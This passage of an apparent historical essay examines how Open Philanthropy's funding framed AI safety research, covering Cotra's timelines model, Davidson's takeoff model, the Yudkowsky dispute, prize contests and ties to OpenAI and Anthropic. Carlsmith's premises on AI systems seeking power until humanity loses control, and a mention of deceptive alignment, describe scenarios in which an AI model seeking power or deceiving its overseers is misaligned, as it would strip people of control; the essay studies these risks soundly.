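As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. If wᵢ is the weight of an anchor, Rᵢ(t) the computing it requires in year t, and A(t) the most that anyone could afford to spend on a training run that year, the chance of transformative AI by then is

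P(t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ(t) ≤ A(t))

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirements every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, which for the medium-horizon network was a thousandfold reduction. Falling hardware prices and larger budgets would raise A(t). Together these assumptions gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

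She had written that the draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asked people not to spread it widely in simplified form. It spread anyway, and Open Philanthropy later put it on a list of its staff's key writings on AI. Some researchers who rejected her date still used her method. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the parameters in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he agreed that his own case for short timelines built on her report and said using her model had changed his intuitions. Another commenter thought he was giving her too much credit.

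This is better evidence of framing than agreement about the date would be, because someone who uses Cotra's spreadsheet to argue for 2030 has still accepted that the question is mostly about computing power.

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) first described why agents much more intelligent than people might seek power over them. It then broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

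| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
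| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Adding only ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result to about 12 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later.

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report, including some by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Soares, of MIRI, also wrote a critique, published with Carlsmith's answers inserted (Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*). The report was reaching newcomers too, since a participant in a training programme on machine learning safety wrote a summary of it for a project.

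Tom Davidson studied how fast AI would improve as it approached human ability, a question Cotra's model had mostly left out. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In his model, investment and better algorithms increase the effective computing available for training, and AI systems then speed up further research. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he acknowledged that Cotra's report had inspired the framework. He has since moved to Forethought, where he has argued that better software might produce very rapid progress even without more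 chips.

Epoch AI's staff programmed Davidson's model and ran its simulations (Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). They also built a website where anyone could change its assumptions. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, hosted a presentation of the draft in March 2023 (GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). Both organisations have received Open Philanthropy money, so their interest is weaker evidence of influence than interest from a university department with no connection to the funder. They may have been interested because they found the model useful or because they knew their funder did. Kannegieter, a critic, sent Davidson five arguments for longer timelines and then published them with Davidson's encouragement.

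### Did these beliefs control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks Open Philanthropy's reports did a great deal of harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the organisation assumed in its grantmaking that AI was about thirty years away and unlikely to kill everyone. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant depended on the views Cotra and Carlsmith represented, so MIRI should address its case to those views. He also accused Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which means splitting an event into many steps, underestimating the chance of each, and multiplying them to get a number that is much too small.

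Yudkowsky asked people to prove him wrong, but said that tolerance of dissent inside the organisation would not impress him. He wanted cases in which people with more alarming views had controlled substantial money. That standard is sensible, because an organisation can hold lively debates and still fund only one side.

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with Open Philanthropy funding, replied on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had described the beliefs more or less correctly. Around 2020, he said, Open Philanthropy as a whole seemed to expect AI in about thirty years and to put the chance of ruin at about 10 per cent. But he doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because people generally try to influence the scenarios where they have the most leverage, which are those where AI comes soon and goes badly.

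He also described asking someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a particular question. The person declined to answer, for fear that grantees would fit their views to the funder's. He found this frustrating and replied that his group was already opinionated enough. This is only one recollection, but it shows that at least one staff member worried about influencing grantees and tried to limit that influence. Open Philanthropy must have made this harder by publishing hundreds of pages on the same subjects. He agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, but he thought they did so mostly because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers.

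Another commenter, evidently Karnofsky, had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He said he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if AI were ten, five or even three years away. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, which he thought was enough to justify urgent action, and he could have sympathised with someone who said 40 or 50. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. He also argued that a person can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts. That is true, but a funder's forecasts can still influence researchers who never see how it makes its decisions.

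Open Philanthropy's record counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's account. It kept funding MIRI until 2020 despite disagreeing with much of MIRI's outlook, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he would have given AI a lower priority if there had been no chance of it arriving within twenty years. But all the MIRI grants came before Carlsmith's report, and MIRI did not seek money for several years afterwards, so the grants can't show how Open Philanthropy treated MIRI's views after 2020.

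When someone asked why earnest researchers would produce bad work just because their funder was complacent, Yudkowsky expected the causes to be "selection effects" and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed, and he relied mostly on what he had seen as an outsider and former applicant.

One part of the exchange comes closer to a test. Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters had understated AI progress because they sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. A commenter compared their forecasts with Cotra's. Her 2020 report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, but two years later the superforecasters thought the largest run of 2024 would cost only $35 million. If they had been trying to please the funder, they should have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy secretly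 wanted them to disagree in the more cautious direction, but conceded that the superforecasters might just have produced "an honest terrible report". His suggestion is hard to take seriously as it stands, because it could explain agreement and disagreement equally well.

### Paying for disagreement

The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest raises a similar problem. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's thinking about when artificial general intelligence would arrive and whether humanity would lose control of it. Three economists won one first prize for arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gave no reason to expect AI to suddenly escape its training. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also won a prize.

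Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk, and the list of winners supports his complaint. But the contest is also evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy rewards only those who share its fears, because Open Philanthropy had justified large grants by the danger of AI and then awarded prizes to people who argued that the danger was smaller.

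There are reasons not to make too much of Open Philanthropy's contest. The charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, had started a similar one before the company collapsed in 2022. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Open Philanthropy would not have run its own contest if FTX hadn't started one, and that it had not been excited by the entries. A prize is also a single payment, which can't sustain a sceptical research group for long.

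The funder's attitude to disagreement may also depend on who disagrees. A challenge to Cotra's dates contributes to a debate that Open Philanthropy's staff consider important. Someone who thinks the whole debate distracts from present harms, such as discrimination by AI systems, has little reason to enter a contest about extinction.

### What counts as AI safety?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this wider question in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They traced how effective altruism, research on existential risk and AI safety had brought several communities together. They then looked at four ways this larger community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

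They argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice on how to work on it, and enter a competition whose judges belong to the same community. The student's papers and forum posts then help persuade the next student, and nobody has to order anyone to work on alignment.

Open Philanthropy has supported many of these activities, so the study describes a plausible way its money could affect framing. But Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones in the same detail. Many academic fields also have career advice, prizes and insiders who review one another's papers. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or only seems so because so many of its arguments take place on public forums. A description of the community also cannot show how it would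 have developed with less of Open Philanthropy's money.

The introduction to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* is much harsher. It describes the field as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and says it owes much to American hostility to China. Neither charge settles whether the underlying worries are correct, because a community can reinforce a true belief in the same way as a false one.

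Burrell and Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* in which the study appeared, were more concerned with the AI industry. In *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), they argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seemed to limit what researchers could say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a historian would have to separate Open Philanthropy's influence from that of companies with far larger budgets.

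The funder's influence may be clearest in how people use the field's name. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that researchers and organisations often talk as if AI safety were mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They argued for the simplest possible definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would put work on bias, misinformation and privacy on the same footing as alignment.

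MIRI and others were using the narrower meaning of "AI safety" before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. But Open Philanthropy called its programme "potential risks from advanced AI", and a funder that supplies most of a field's philanthropic money can make one meaning the normal one just by funding the people who use it. A researcher on algorithmic bias might find that "AI safety" no longer includes her work, even though she hasn't changed topic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

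### "Democratising Risk"

Researchers sometimes hold back because they expect a patron to object. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, released the paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk had relied too much on one moral and technological vision that few people shared, and that more of the public should have a say in defining and managing such risks.

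In an accompanying post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that getting the paper published had been miserable. Many readers had given helpful comments, but some, including senior scholars, had urged her and Kemp not to publish it. Some worried that if the two criticized central figures in effective altruism, they or their institutions would lose money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this worry was justified, but thought the fear itself was harmful.

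Nick Beckstead, who had recently left Open Philanthropy to run FTX's charitable fund, said in the comments that the paper would not count against its authors in any decision he made. Karnofsky also commented, agreeing with Beckstead and saying that he was glad they had published it and that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Other commenters thought some of the reviewers had simply found the arguments weak.

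Nobody has produced evidence that a funder made a threat, and Karnofsky's reply was about as clear as such a reply could be. But the episode suggests that experienced people in the field believed criticism could hurt a researcher's chances of funding. A junior researcher who hears this in private may drop a paper before any officer can offer reassurance. The same thing may have happened on a larger scale after Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects in 2024. To find out whether the fear was justified, someone would have to compare how critics' later applications fared with how those of similar researchers who had kept quiet did.

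### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, but it did not expect the money to be the main benefit. Under the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

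Framing was one of the stated aims of Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within twenty years, and it hoped that a close relationship with such a company would give work on AI risk more "legitimacy". It said that much of its other AI funding was meant to "help build a general field and culture" more than to support any particular line of research.

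Open Philanthropy also wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us". Kay had to reconstruct the shared outlook of Caltech and the Foundation from letters and speeches, but Open Philanthropy itself gave shared values as a reason for the partnership. It did not claim that the two agreed on everything. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might prove dangerous. Open Philanthropy hoped that their different starting assumptions would lead to useful discussions.

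Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties on the same page. Its advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied by proposing the much larger partnership. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

The disclosure lets readers judge the risk of favouritism, but it doesn't remove it. When the same people advise the funder, work for the grantee and live with the officer, it is hard to tell whose agenda anyone is following. Amodei and Christiano may have influenced Open Philanthropy as much as Karnofsky influenced OpenAI. Kay similarly thought that influence had run both ways at Caltech.

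Both Amodeis co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela, left OpenAI's board in 2021 and later disclosed that she held significant equity in both companies. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff at the start of 2025, and Carlsmith moved there from Open Philanthropy later that year.

An officer with these connections might hesitate to fund harsh criticism of Anthropic, though the connections alone don't show that any officer did. The connections also make it a mistake to treat Anthropic's research as completely independent evidence. If Open Philanthropy's grantees and Anthropic's employees consider the same problem important, they may have reached that view separately or through ten years of talking to the same few people.

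### Worries older than the money

Worries about AI are older than both Open Philanthropy and MIRI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer".

Some grantees disagreed with the funder's best-known forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Yudkowsky, reported an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, which also had an Open Philanthropy grant. Each independently drew a curve of when they expected artificial general intelligence. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Both men were defending their own circle eight years after the exercise,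 though Ord still had the curves to support his account.

The eight differed by up to 55 years about the date, but they agreed that it mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy probably influenced that shared belief more than anyone's estimate, though many of these people had come to Oxford because they already thought the date mattered.

Concern about extinction also extends well beyond the field. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but most of the respondents had not, and very few of them worked on AI safety. A funder could hardly have created such widespread concern, but it could pay some of the people who shared it to work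 on the problem.
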